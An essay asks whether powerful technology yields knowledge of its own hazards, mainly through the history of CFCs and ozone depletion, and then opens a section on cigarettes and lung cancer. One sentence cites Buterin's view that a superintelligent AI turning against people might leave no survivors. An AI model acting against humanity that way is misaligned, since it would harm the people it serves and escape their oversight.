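# Does powerful technology produce the knowledge of its own hazards?

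## The claim and how to test it

New technologies often cause harm that their makers did not foresee. Chemists developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) for refrigerators, but these gases damage the ozone layer, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light. Cigarettes cause lung cancer, lead from petrol poisons children, and carbon dioxide from coal and oil warms the climate. Scientists eventually worked out what was happening in each case.

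Some optimists about technology conclude from such cases that a society needs a good deal of science to do large-scale damage, and that the same science will let it detect the damage. If they are right, people can develop technology quickly and trust scientists to notice when something goes wrong. But if the knowledge tends to come late or by chance, there is more reason to look for dangers before a technology spreads.

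A *hazard* is a way a technology can cause harm, whether or not anyone knows of it. The optimists' argument is about how people come to know of hazards, which is a separate question from what they do next. A government may know for decades that a product kills and still allow its sale.

### The argument in steps

The argument runs roughly like this:

1. People gain power over nature by understanding it.
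2. The same understanding, with the instruments and wealth that accompany it, can reveal the side effects of using that power.
3. So a society with more power over nature will know more about the consequences of what it does.

The first step is only partly true. To sell a refrigerant, a company has to know that the gas cools well and does not burn or poison anyone, but not where the gas will be in forty years. Predicting that may require sciences the makers never studied.

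Optimists also have to assume that in a powerful society someone will usually look for side effects, and soon enough. Science that can reveal a side effect does so only if someone looks, and people look for many reasons, such as curiosity, a research grant, a lawsuit or a sick relative. Whether someone looks in time depends on institutions and luck as well as on science, and one can only check the assumption against actual cases.

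The philosopher John Danaher met a similar difficulty with techno-optimism, the view that good prevails over bad and that technology plays a key part in this. His paper *Techno-Optimism* lists four premises that such an optimist must defend, which concern the facts, values, how the facts measure up to those values, and the role of technology. He concludes that the strong forms of the view are indefensible, but that a modest form, which relies on people working for a good outcome, may survive. The claim about hazards is narrower and needs no theory of the good, but it also comes in different strengths, and people shift from one to another.

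### Three versions of the claim

*Detection* occurs when the evidence that a hazard is real becomes good enough to persuade independent experts. An *early warning* is a reasoned public statement, made before detection, that a hazard may exist. The *detection lag* is the time from the first wide use of a technology to detection, and the *action lag* is the time from detection to measures that substantially reduce the harm.

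The *weak claim* is that technological societies eventually learn of the hazards they create. A hazard that stayed hidden forever would refute it, but nobody could cite one without having detected it. Nor could anyone report a hazard that had wiped out the society that made it. Because of this *selection effect*, the record can contain only hazards that somebody detected and survived, so a long list of them is poor evidence even for the weak claim. The nearest thing to a counterexample would be a hazard that people found only by chance, or only after most of the harm was done.

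The *middle claim*, that greater technological capability shortens the detection lag, is easier to test. It would be false if lags for comparable hazards had not shortened as science advanced, or if well-equipped countries had found hazards no sooner than others.

The word "comparable" is hard to apply because of *latency*, the time between exposure to a hazard and visible harm, which no computer can shorten. Suppose a substance causes disease after 20 years, and its use doubles every 10 years. At any moment, 1 − 2^(−20/10), or three quarters, of all exposure so far falls within the last 20 years, so doctors who count the sick see the results of only the oldest quarter. To learn of the hazard sooner, people need evidence from another source, such as chemistry or animal tests.

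The *strong claim* is that detection keeps ahead of the creation of hazards, so that greater capability makes a society safer. It does not follow from the middle claim, as a little arithmetic shows. In a steady state, the number of undetected hazards equals the rate at which people create hazards multiplied by the average time taken to detect them. Suppose a society creates two hazards a year and takes 30 years to detect each. It lives with 60 undetected hazards. If science then halves the detection time to 15 years while industry triples the rate to six a year, the society lives with 90, even though detection is twice as fast. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, fears this kind of outcome if superintelligent AI speeds up the creation of problems.

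A growing backlog of that kind would count against the strong claim. So would a single hazard that did irreversible, catastrophic harm before anyone detected it, even if the society had handled all the others well.

### Four routes from technology to knowledge

Technology could yield knowledge of hazards through better instruments, better theory and computation, data from wide use, and wealth that pays for research. The test in each case is whether the hazardous technology itself or an unrelated science supplied the knowledge. If it was usually an unrelated science, then a technology can become powerful without producing knowledge of its own hazards.

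Instruments show people what their senses cannot. In "The Environment", a chapter of *Enlightenment Now*, Steven Pinker notes that the Earth looks infinite to one person, whereas scientists can detect pollutants too small to see and damage to ecosystems too gradual to notice. In *Pale Blue Dot*, the astronomer Carl Sagan (1994) recalls that the spacecraft Mariner 9 reached Mars in 1971 during a global dust storm, and its infrared spectrometer showed that the high atmosphere was warmer and the surface colder than they should have been. Sagan and his colleague James Pollack tried to calculate why. Over the next twelve years, the work led from Martian dust to volcanoes on Earth and finally to nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities would cause after a nuclear war.

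Nuclear weapons did not supply that instrument. By Sagan's account, the governments that built well over 60,000 of them had overlooked the effect. But the arms race unintentionally helped to pay for the discovery. Sagan doubted that the United States would have sent out its planetary probes without the Apollo moon programme, and he thought Apollo was mainly about the Cold War, including the wish to show what American rockets could do.

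Theory and computation can reveal harm before it happens. Sagan again took his examples from planetary science. The chemists who warned about CFCs used reaction rates from research that NASA had partly funded because Venus has chlorine in its atmosphere. James Hansen, who developed one of the major climate models, wrote his doctoral thesis on Venus. Other planets also help test climate models. A modeller can adjust a model to match Earth's present climate and still get useless results for a much warmer Earth. The model is more trustworthy if the same physics also gives the right climate for Mars and Venus, and Sagan reported that the models of his day did very well on both.

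None of this theory came from the refrigerator or coal industries. By contrast, the physicists who designed the atomic bomb could use their own theory to ask whether the first test might set fire to the atmosphere, because the same physics applied to both the weapon and that particular danger.

Wide use also produces evidence in a cruder way, when people come to harm and others notice. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky built a theory of safety on this in *Searching for Safety*, arguing that taking risks makes life safer because people learn from errors how to recover in better shape. *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, Reason's review of the book, describes how a free society lets huge numbers of people try small things, some of them get hurt, and the rest learn where the dangers are. Fewer trials mean fewer errors, but "without these errors, there is also less new learning," as Wildavsky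 puts it in a line quoted in *Carrying the Fire*.

Aviation is a good case for him. The de Havilland Comet was the first commercial jet airliner, and after three of them crashed its sales never recovered. Nielsen points out that rival manufacturers studied the failures and built much safer aircraft. The harm was sudden and visible, and everyone knew which product to blame. He contrasts this with asbestos, leaded fuel and carbon dioxide, where the harm is slow, or falls on people who never bought the product. Wide use then generates plenty of victims and very little information, unless someone has kept records of who was exposed to what. (A chatbot, which can log every conversation, is much better placed in this respect than a cigarette.)

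Wealth is the least direct route. Wildavsky (1980), in *Richer is Safer*, observed that between 1870 and 1970 nearly every increase in industry and wealth came with an increase in safety from accident and disease. Pinker adds that as countries grow richer, their citizens begin to care about clean air and can afford it. Both observations are about safety, which can improve without anyone detecting a new hazard, as when people eat better and drink cleaner water. Wealth helps detection by paying for scientists whose work has no obvious use. Having many of them helps because nobody knows beforehand which ones a society will need.

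Only wide use regularly provides evidence from the hazardous technology itself, and that evidence is harm to people. The other routes depend on how broad a society's science is. A country could excel at industrial chemistry but have nobody studying the upper atmosphere, so it could make CFCs without learning that they damage the ozone layer.

### How far the optimists go

The physicist David Deutsch makes the most general version of the argument. He told Horgan, in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, that all evils are due to lack of knowledge, and that only the laws of physics limit the creation of more knowledge. In his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he argues that problems are inevitable but soluble. He says caution gives less protection than it seems to, because disasters can also come from things people already do, and nobody can take precautions against an unforeseen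 problem. He concludes that the best preparation is a rich society with a large research community.

Deutsch rejects the strong claim outright. He thinks that expecting people always to solve their problems in time is as much a fallacy as prophesying doom. He also thinks humanity has been lucky with the climate. If the atmosphere had been somewhat more sensitive, disaster could have struck in 1902, when there were no computers and almost no atmospheric physicists. Deutsch thinks millions would have begun to die before anyone understood why. This somewhat understates what was known by then, because the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius had calculated in 1896 that more carbon dioxide would warm the Earth, although his calculation was an early warning rather than a detection.

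Wildavsky distinguished anticipation, which means heading off suspected dangers, from resilience, which means coping with dangers once they have appeared. In *Anticipation Versus Resilience*, he argued that anticipation is the better strategy only if people know what will go wrong, when, how and how badly, and then act on that knowledge. He still accepted that society should sometimes prevent large-scale harm in advance. This exception is broader than it looks, because trial and error works only when errors show up soon and most people survive them, and several of the worst hazards of the twentieth century fail one of those conditions.

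In *Trial Without Error*, a letter written days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Wildavsky (1979) argued that real risks could hardly have risen so quickly in so many fields at once, and that the causes of the new anxiety lay more in people than in the world. His position is also puzzling because it would suit the optimists better if the hazards had been there for years and science had just become good enough to find them.

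Sagan's version of the claim is modest. He used his cases to argue for funding planetary exploration, and he picked hazards that planetary science could help explain or address, a list that doesn't include lead or tobacco. He stresses above all that the discoveries were accidental. The ozone chemists were doing basic research, and nobody had asked them to look for dangers. This can be read as encouraging, because curiosity turned out to be useful, or as a sign that no one was watching for hazards.

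In a November 2023 essay on techno-optimism, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues that newer technology often fixes problems caused by older technology, but only when people make an effort to fix them. His examples include the ozone layer, which is recovering because governments signed a treaty, and solar panels, which became cheap because decades of worry about the climate led people to fund and improve them. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, adds that progress sometimes means giving up a technology, as with asbestos and the pesticide DDT. Buterin's examples are mostly about repair, and in each case someone had already identified the problem. People could also live with these problems for years while they worked on them. Buterin treats AI as a possible exception because a superintelligent AI that turned against people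 might leave no survivors.

So none of the four defends the strong claim. People who cite them for it have usually left out the qualifications.

### Jonas, Collingridge and Beck

The philosopher Hans Jonas took nearly the opposite view in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He argued that modern technology affects the whole planet and future generations, while people's ability to predict its effects falls behind their power to produce them. He thought this gap itself mattered morally, and that when the stakes are high enough, people should give more weight to pessimistic forecasts than to optimistic ones.

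An optimist can fairly answer that a refrigerant's hazards need not be predicted if they are detected early enough, since people can stop making it, but this answer fails for the first test of a nuclear weapon. Jonas's rule also has a drawback, because some forecasts of harm are wrong. Deutsch remembers a 1971 lecture in which the biologist Paul Ehrlich warned that smog and the trails of supersonic aircraft would soon cool the planet disastrously. A *false alarm* is an announced hazard that turned out not to be real, even if governments regulated it. A society that acted on every warning would have very short measured detection lags, but it would give up a great deal to avoid hazards that were not real.

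In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in the life of a technology, people can still change it easily but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, factories, jobs and habits depend on it, and change is slow and expensive. This is compatible with the weak claim and even with the middle one. The dilemma matters because it connects the two lags. The longer a hazard goes undetected, the more people build around the technology, and the longer they then take to act. Collingridge advised preferring technologies that people can alter cheaply once they discover a mistake, which is close to Wildavsky's position.

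In *Risk Society* (1986), the sociologist Ulrich Beck agreed with the optimists that people need science even to know that they are in danger, because nobody can see or taste radioactivity or traces of poison in food. But he also argued that science helped to create these risks, and that scientists then decide what counts as a risk and sell the remedies. When experts insist on strict proof that a substance causes harm, it stays in use while they wait. So if detection means persuading independent experts, the date of detection depends partly on how much proof they demand and how independent they are.

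### What to ask of each case

To compare the cases, one has to put the same questions to all of them.

- **When did wide use begin?** The date of invention is the wrong starting point, because a compound that sits in a laboratory harms almost nobody. A late starting date also makes the detection lag look shorter than it was.
- **Who detected the hazard, and with what?** It might have been the makers, a regulator, a doctor or a scientist with other interests. The instruments, theory or data they used show which route the knowledge took, and whether it had anything to do with the hazardous technology.
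- **How much harm had people already suffered, or become committed to?** Committed harm is harm that will follow from past exposure or emissions even if everyone stops at once. With a long latency it can be larger than the harm anyone has seen.
- **How much was luck?** This calls for some guesswork about what would have happened otherwise. Perhaps someone else would have made the discovery a year later, or perhaps nobody was close. Luck can also lie in nature, as in Deutsch's example of 1902, where a more sensitive climate would have brought the disaster before the science.

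## CFCs and the ozone layer

The ozone layer is the optimists' best example. In 1974 two chemists predicted from theory that CFCs would damage it, before anyone had measured a loss. In 1987 governments agreed to cut CFC production, and the amount of ozone-destroying gas over Antarctica has fallen since about 2000. But the theory was wrong about where the worst damage would occur and how fast, and for a decade most governments waited to see whether it was right.

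Companies began to sell CFCs in the early 1930s. Refrigerators then ran on gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could injure or kill people when they leaked. Thomas Midgley, the General Motors engineer who had already put lead into petrol, wanted a gas that was neither flammable nor toxic. CFCs worked so well that manufacturers later used them in spray cans and foams too. Between 1976 and 1986 the world used roughly 650,000 tonnes a year of the two main kinds, CFC-11 and CFC-12, according to Müller, Bengtsson and colleagues in *Paul J. Crutzen*, a collection of memories of the atmospheric chemist.

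### The prediction of 1974

The British scientist James Lovelock invented the electron capture detector, which detects tiny traces of certain gases because their molecules readily capture electrons. It happens to be especially sensitive to CFC-11. Lovelock found the gas in the air near his home in western Ireland, and then in every sample he tested on a 1971 voyage from England to Antarctica. The atmosphere held about as much CFC-11 as companies had ever made, so hardly anything was removing it.

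Lovelock wrote in his 1973 paper that CFCs posed no conceivable hazard, and he thought they would be useful for tracing the movement of air. The year before, DuPont had invited its competitors to a meeting on the ecology of these gases. It pointed out that nearly a billion pounds of CFCs were escaping into the air each year and said it would be prudent to look for effects on plants and animals. Nineteen companies then set up a research programme, which eventually spent at least $20 million.

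Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, had spent years working on radioactive tracers with money from the US Atomic Energy Commission. Rowland (1995), in *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry*, recalls wanting to know whether chemists understood the atmosphere well enough to predict what would happen to a new man-made molecule. The Commission let him study the question, provided that he paid for it from his funding for work on radioactivity. Mario Molina, who had just joined the group, chose the problem from several that Rowland offered him. Neither had much experience in atmospheric chemistry.

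Molina and Rowland began by looking for anything in the lower atmosphere that would remove CFC-11. Sunlight breaks up coloured gases such as chlorine, rain washes out gases that dissolve easily in water, and oxidation destroys almost any gas with a carbon-hydrogen bond. CFC-11 is colourless, barely dissolves and contains no hydrogen. The inertness that made it safe in a kitchen also let it survive until it drifted up to 25 or 30 kilometres, above most of the ozone. There, ultraviolet light breaks the molecule apart and releases chlorine atoms. Only a tiny share of the gas is that high at any time, so it breaks down slowly. Molina and Rowland calculated that an average molecule of CFC-11 would last about 40 to 75 years, and one of CFC-12 about 75 to 150.

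They then asked what the chlorine would do. Chemists had already measured the relevant reactions in the laboratory, and two of them form a cycle:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first reaction, a chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone (O₃), forming chlorine monoxide (ClO) and ordinary oxygen (O₂). In the second, the chlorine monoxide reacts with a free oxygen atom, which might otherwise have formed new ozone, to produce ordinary oxygen and a chlorine atom. The net effect is O₃ + O → 2 O₂, and the chlorine atom can then react with more ozone.

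A chlorine atom drops out of the cycle when it reacts with something other than ozone, such as methane, but the compound it forms can later break up and release it. At that height, the atom is also about 1,000 times more likely to react with ozone. Rowland estimates that each chlorine atom destroys about 100,000 ozone molecules in total. Since a molecule of CFC-11 has three chlorine atoms and weighs nearly three times as much as a molecule of ozone, a tonne of CFC-11 can eventually destroy about 100,000 tonnes of ozone, although sunlight continually makes more.

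Measurements soon supported part of the theory. In 1975 two groups sent empty containers up on balloons to collect air from the stratosphere, the layer between about 15 and 50 kilometres where most of the ozone is. They found that the amount of CFC-11 fell with height just as Molina and Rowland had calculated. Twenty years later, the best estimates of the gases' atmospheric lifetimes, based on comparing what companies had released with what was still in the air, were 50 years for CFC-11 and 102 for CFC-12.

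This knowledge came from a sensitive detector, laboratory chemistry and the Venus research that Sagan described. Lovelock and Rowland were also lucky to have each other's work, since Lovelock had measured CFCs in the air but thought them harmless, and Rowland had no measurements of his own. But Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone had also found the cycle by which chlorine destroys ozone in 1973, while studying volcanoes and the exhaust of the planned space shuttle. With Lovelock's results in print, someone would probably have connected them to the chlorine cycle within a few years.

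### An earlier warning about aircraft

Some chemists were already worried about supersonic airliners, which would fly in the stratosphere. In 1970 Crutzen described how nitrogen oxides destroy ozone in a cycle much like the one for chlorine. In 1971 Harold Johnston warned that exhaust from a large fleet could seriously damage the ozone layer. Congress stopped funding the American airliner that year, partly because of its cost and noise, and the Department of Transportation then paid for a large study of the stratosphere. In the end only Concorde and its Soviet rival carried passengers, in small numbers.

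So scientists studied this hazard before a fleet of aircraft existed. They had some advantages they lacked with CFCs. Engineers knew how high the aircraft would fly and what the engines would emit, whereas nobody had planned to put refrigerants in the stratosphere. And because the government was paying, opponents had an obvious occasion to ask about side effects.

The warning may also have been too strong. In the late 1970s chemists remeasured one important reaction and found it much faster than they had thought. This reduced the calculated ozone loss from aircraft, and for a time some models even gave a small gain. Nitrogen oxides do destroy ozone, so it would be unfair to call Johnston's warning a false alarm, but nobody tested his prediction with a real fleet.

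### The forecasts before 1985

Forecasts of ozone loss from CFCs also changed repeatedly. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1976 that continued releases would eventually destroy about 7 percent of the ozone. It raised the estimate to over 16 percent in 1979, then lowered it to between 5 and 9 percent in 1982 and between 2 and 4 percent in 1984. The estimates changed because scientists measured reaction rates more accurately and discovered new steps in the chemistry. Times Higher Education's *A warm weather warning* describes how these changes strengthened the case of people who stressed the uncertainty, while a strong industry lobby and the Reagan administration slowed regulation.

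The United States, Canada, Sweden and Norway restricted CFCs in spray cans in the late 1970s, but other uses continued almost everywhere. The concentration of CFC-11 in the northern hemisphere rose from about 70 parts per trillion in 1971 to 170 in 1979 and 250 in 1987. The gas was still building up in 1984, when the official estimate of its effect was the lowest yet.

### The hole over Antarctica

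In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their station at Halley Bay was falling sharply every spring. They used a Dobson spectrometer, a ground instrument that the physicist Gordon Dobson designed in the 1920s. It compares sunlight at two ultraviolet wavelengths, one that ozone absorbs and one that it hardly affects, and the ratio shows how much ozone lies overhead. Scientists express the result in Dobson units, a hundred of which correspond to a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick at ground-level pressure.

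In the 1960s the average October ozone level at Halley Bay was 300 to 320 Dobson units. It started to fall in the late 1970s and was below 200 in 1984. Farman's group suggested that CFCs were responsible, because the decline matched the rise in CFCs. According to the press release for the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, which Crutzen, Molina and Rowland shared, negotiations over CFCs had no real urgency until this discovery, and the ozone loss was at times far greater than earlier calculations had suggested.

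Britain had set up the station for the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, a worldwide programme of research on the Earth that had nothing to do with CFCs, and the staff had kept measuring ozone afterwards. Without the readings from before the decline, Farman could not have known that the low levels were new.

NASA had a far more modern instrument in orbit, the Total Ozone Mapping Spectrometer on the Nimbus-7 satellite. It had measured ozone over the whole hemisphere since late 1978, and it had recorded the hole. The software marked readings below 180 units as probable errors, because nobody had ever seen values so low, but it kept them, contrary to a popular story that NASA's computers threw the data away. In 1984 NASA scientists noticed that the suspect readings clustered over Antarctica. They checked them against the ground instrument at the South Pole, which gave normal values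 that later turned out to be wrong. They were still working on the problem when Farman's paper appeared. In 1986 they published maps showing that the loss covered the entire south polar region.

At a conference in 1984, the Japanese researcher Shigeru Chubachi had also reported strikingly low ozone over Syowa station in Antarctica, but his report drew little attention. With three groups so close to the discovery, Farman's team probably brought it forward by only a year or two. As the satellite data show, better instruments can create a different problem by producing more readings than people can check by eye. Someone must then decide beforehand which values are believable, and can easily mistake signs of a new hazard for instrument error.

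### Why the models had no hole

Molina and Rowland's cycle needs free oxygen atoms, which are scarce in the cold lower stratosphere over Antarctica. The models therefore predicted that most ozone loss would occur much higher, near 40 kilometres. They represented the stratosphere almost entirely as a mixture of gases, in which most of the chlorine is held in two compounds that do not destroy ozone, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate.

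Antarctic winter changes this. A ring of strong winds, the polar vortex, traps the air in darkness, and the temperature drops to about −80°C, cold enough for thin clouds to form in the stratosphere. Rowland sets out what follows:

1. On the surfaces of the cloud particles, the two harmless compounds react and release chlorine in forms that sunlight can easily split.
2. Nitric acid stays behind in the particles, so the air runs short of the nitrogen dioxide that would normally lock the chlorine up again.
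3. When the sun returns in spring, it frees the chlorine atoms, which attack ozone and form ClO.
4. With so much ClO about, its molecules react with each other. Sunlight breaks up the product and frees the chlorine for another round.

This cycle turns two ozone molecules into three molecules of ordinary oxygen and needs no free oxygen atoms. It can destroy most of the ozone at these heights in six or seven weeks.

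Some of this evidence was available before 1985. A satellite instrument had detected the clouds by 1982, and Rowland and a colleague presented work on the reactions of chlorine nitrate at a meeting in 1984. Modellers left such reactions out because few people had measured them and nobody had a reason to think they mattered. More computing power would not have helped, since a computer can only calculate the reactions that someone has put into the model.

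In 1985, natural changes in the winds or in nitrogen chemistry could also have explained the ozone loss. Expeditions in 1986 and 1987 settled the question. The clearest evidence came from the ER-2, a high-flying research aircraft that flew from southern Chile into the vortex with instruments for both ClO and ozone. On 23 August 1987, the instruments measured high levels of ClO inside the vortex, but the ozone was still intact because the sun had returned only a few days earlier. By 16 September, about two-thirds of the ozone had gone. Along the ragged edge of the vortex, ozone fell wherever ClO rose.

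That same day, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to halve CFC production by the end of the century. They acted without the aircraft results, on an early warning and an ozone hole that nobody had fully explained, because they thought waiting might be worse. The treaty let them tighten the limits as knowledge improved. In London in 1990, they agreed to phase out CFCs completely by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992, they moved the date for industrial countries to 1996.

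The Northern Hemisphere was losing ozone too, but statistical studies up to 1985 had found no significant decline there. In 1986 Rowland and Neil Harris analysed the measurements from Arosa, a Swiss village with a record that began in 1931, separately for each calendar month. They found a clear loss in several autumn and winter months after 1970. Ozone varies much more from year to year in late winter than in summer, so an analysis of the whole record can miss a change confined to certain months. An international panel then found winter losses at all 18 northern stations with long enough records. According to Rowland, this news, together with the ozone hole, quickly changed the manufacturers' minds.

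The best date for detection is probably 1987, about 57 years after CFCs went on sale, when the expeditions linked the ozone hole to chlorine. One could argue for 1976, when the National Academy of Sciences accepted the basic theory, which would make the lag about 46 years. The early warning came 44 years after the first sales, and for most of that time nobody had the means to see the problem.

By 1987, the CFCs already in the air were bound to do a great deal of harm. CFC-12 has an average lifetime of 102 years, so about 61 percent of what was in the air at the time of the treaty would still be there 50 years later. Ozone over the northern temperate zone kept falling, and by 1995 the loss was close to 10 percent in winter and spring. It was harder to determine how much extra ultraviolet light had reached the ground, because nobody had kept well-calibrated measurements over several decades.

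### How close it came to going worse

In his Nobel lecture, *My Life with O3, NOx and Other YZOxs*, Crutzen (1995) considered what would have happened if industry had developed bromine compounds instead of CFCs. He thought the world would have faced a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and in all seasons during the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to identify the cause, and he concluded that humanity had been extremely lucky. Mother Jones' *Our Lucky Ozone Escape* (2010) adds that this might have harmed life on the Earth's surface, including crops and the single-celled organisms at the base of the ocean food chain.

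Atom for atom, bromine destroys about 60 times as much ozone as chlorine, because sunlight easily breaks down the compounds that bind it in inactive form. Much of it therefore stays active even without polar clouds. Industry used some bromine compounds, called halons, mostly in fire extinguishers, and a few freezers used one as a refrigerant.

It is less certain that companies would have released bromine on the scale of CFCs. Bromine is much scarcer than chlorine and costs more, which would have made it less attractive for spray cans. Dobson instruments had also been measuring ozone since the 1920s, and there were many more of them after 1957, so scientists would have noticed a worldwide loss quickly even if they could not explain it. It is fair to conclude that the choice of chlorine gave scientists more time, though Midgley and his colleagues made that choice without knowing it would affect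 ozone.

Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues (2009) simulated the "world avoided," in which there was no treaty and production of ozone-destroying gases grew by 3 percent a year. Their model combined chemistry, sunlight and winds. By 2020 the simulated world had lost 17 percent of its ozone compared with 1980, and by 2065 it had lost 67 percent. Polar ozone holes lasted all year. In the 2050s, ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics fell almost to zero, because the air there had become cold enough for the same kind of surface reactions that destroy ozone over Antarctica. By 2060, summer levels of the ultraviolet light that causes sunburn had more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes.

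These numbers are an upper limit on what the treaty prevented, since nobody thinks people would have kept making CFCs for 80 years while this happened. They also show that chlorine depleted ozone fairly slowly. Even with unchecked growth in CFCs, the global loss would have stayed below a fifth until 2020, giving scientists 30 more years to find the cause. If industry had used bromine instead, as in Crutzen's scenario, they might have had no extra time.

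### Keeping watch since the treaty

Countries have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that serves the treaty. The 2022 scientific assessment expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

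The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to this recovery. The 2025 hole was one of the smallest in recent decades (WMO, 2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA, 2026) attributes the difference to weather, explaining that an unusually strong polar vortex kept a larger area cold enough for ozone loss. It says the 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if levels of ozone-depleting chemicals had been as high as in 2000. Scientists need long, unbroken records to distinguish the effects of weather from a real change.

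They also need records of the gases themselves, because countries' own reports can be wrong. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues found that the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere had been falling only about half as fast since 2012 as before. Someone was evidently making it again, in breach of the treaty. A year later, another group used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 percent of the new emissions to eastern China. There were too few stations elsewhere to show where the rest had come from. Within a few years, global emissions had dropped back.

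A slower leak is legal because the treaty does not limit ozone-depleting substances that factories use as feedstocks, the raw materials for other chemicals. In the 1990s the treaty's technical advisers estimated that well-run plants lost about 0.5 percent of what they made, and they expected this use to shrink. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) show in *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* that feedstock use grew by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024, and that the typical loss is 3.6 percent.

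Emissions of carbon tetrachloride, a solvent also used as a feedstock, suggested that the assumed leak rate was too low. After countries phased out its other uses in 2010, tens of thousands of tonnes still entered the air each year, more than leaks at that rate, by-products and old landfills could explain. Researchers raised the estimated leakage for that gas to 4.3 percent of production. For the other gases, they estimated emissions from measurements of the air, compared them with the production that countries reported, and checked the result against estimates of losses at each stage of manufacture.

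Reimann and colleagues calculate that if leakage continues at current rates, ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine over the mid-latitudes will return to their 1980 level in 2073, instead of 2066, the date if plants had kept leakage to 0.5 percent. The range for this 7-year delay is 6 to 11 years. Ozone itself may recover sooner, partly because carbon dioxide cools the upper stratosphere and slows the reactions that destroy ozone. Some of the growth comes from making replacements for earlier CFC substitutes, and some from a plastic used in electric car batteries. Replacing CFCs has therefore helped prolong the hazard it was meant to end, and the assumption that allowed this took about 30 years to correct.

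Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) lists debris from satellites and rockets among the emerging threats to the ozone layer. Satellites leave particles of aluminium oxide as they burn up, and chlorine compounds can react on such particles somewhat as they do on polar clouds. In 2023 Daniel Murphy of NOAA and colleagues reported that about a tenth of the larger sulphuric acid particles they sampled in the stratosphere contained aluminium and other metals from spacecraft. Nobody has yet measured an ozone loss from this, so it is still an early warning, but the number of satellites is growing fast.

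Every four years a large panel of scientists reviews the science of ozone depletion. The full text of the latest review, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is due at the end of December and also covers proposals to cool the climate by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere. These reviews depend on continued measurements, but in *World Ozone Day* (2025) the International Ozone Commission warned that long-running satellite, balloon and ground observations might lose their funding. In September 2026 the WMO said that the global network of ground stations was shrinking, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

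In November 2026 the treaty's members met in Kigali and discussed building new stations to monitor the controlled gases in regions that have few, particularly in the Global South. They agreed that the gaps were important but did not agree on the arrangements for the host countries, and the meeting ended without a decision.

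## Cigarettes and lung cancer

Chemists predicted from theory that CFCs would destroy ozone, but nobody knew enough about how cancer starts to predict the danger of cigarettes in the same way. Doctors and statisticians found it by counting deaths and asking patients about their habits, and by then about 80 percent of British men smoked.

### The rise in lung cancer

Until the 1880s, people mostly smoked pipes and cigars. Then factories began rolling cigarettes by machine. *Maintaining momentum*, a 2026 review of lung cancer in the United States, describes how cheap cigarettes, advertising and two world wars spread the habit. In Britain, cigarette smoking was common among young men by 1918.

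Lung cancer was once rare. *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (Doll and Hill, 1950) reports that recorded deaths from it in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. These figures existed because a doctor had to certify the cause of each death and a government office added up the certificates.

Many experts thought doctors had simply become better at recognising the disease. Percy Stocks, the chief medical statistician at that office, replied that recorded deaths had risen as fast in the countryside as in the cities with the best hospitals. Those who accepted that the rise was real proposed several causes. Isaac Adler had suggested tobacco and alcohol in 1912, in the first book devoted to lung cancer. *Epidemiological science and cancer control* recounts that by the 1920s others suspected air pollution, poison gas from the war or the influenza pandemic of 1918. Cars and tarred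 roads had multiplied along with cigarettes, so researchers could not identify the cause from the timing alone.

The first controlled studies came from Germany. In 1939 Franz Hermann Müller sent questionnaires to the relatives of people who had died of lung cancer, and to healthy people for comparison. Only 3 of his 86 male patients were non-smokers, compared with 14 of 86 healthy men. Hothorn and Everitt, in *Incorporating prior knowledge via Bayesian inference*, note that it is unclear how he chose the healthy group. In 1943 Eberhard Schairer and Erich Schöniger also found that lung cancer patients were more likely to have smoked heavily. Scientists writing in English seldom cited either study until much later, partly because of the war, according to *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation*.

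### The London hospitals

After the war, Stocks and the cancer researcher Ernest Kennaway persuaded Britain's Medical Research Council to investigate. Kinlen (2005), in *Sir Richard Doll, epidemiologist*, recalls that the statistician Austin Bradford Hill hired Richard Doll, a young doctor, because Doll had traced men so thoroughly for a survey of stomach ulcers.

Doll and Hill carried out a case-control study, in which researchers compare the pasts of people who have a disease (the cases) with those of similar people who do not (the controls). Twenty London hospitals reported their patients with lung cancer, and an interviewer asked each patient a fixed list of questions. For every case, she also interviewed a patient without cancer of the same sex and five-year age group, in the same hospital at about the same time. Doll and Hill defined a smoker as anyone who had ever smoked at least one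 cigarette a day for a year.

The results for men were:

| | Smokers | Non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | 647 | 2 |
| Other diseases | 622 | 27 |

The researchers had chosen equal numbers of cases and controls, so these figures do not directly give a smoker's chance of getting lung cancer, but they do show the odds of having smoked in each group. The odds were 647 to 2, or about 324 to 1, among the cases and 622 to 27, or about 23 to 1, among the controls. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 14. The statistician Jerome Cornfield showed in the 1950s that this ratio is close to the relative risk when a disease is rare, as Milo Schield records in an annotated bibliography of Cornfield's work. So a man who smoked was roughly 14 times as likely to get lung cancer as a man who did not.

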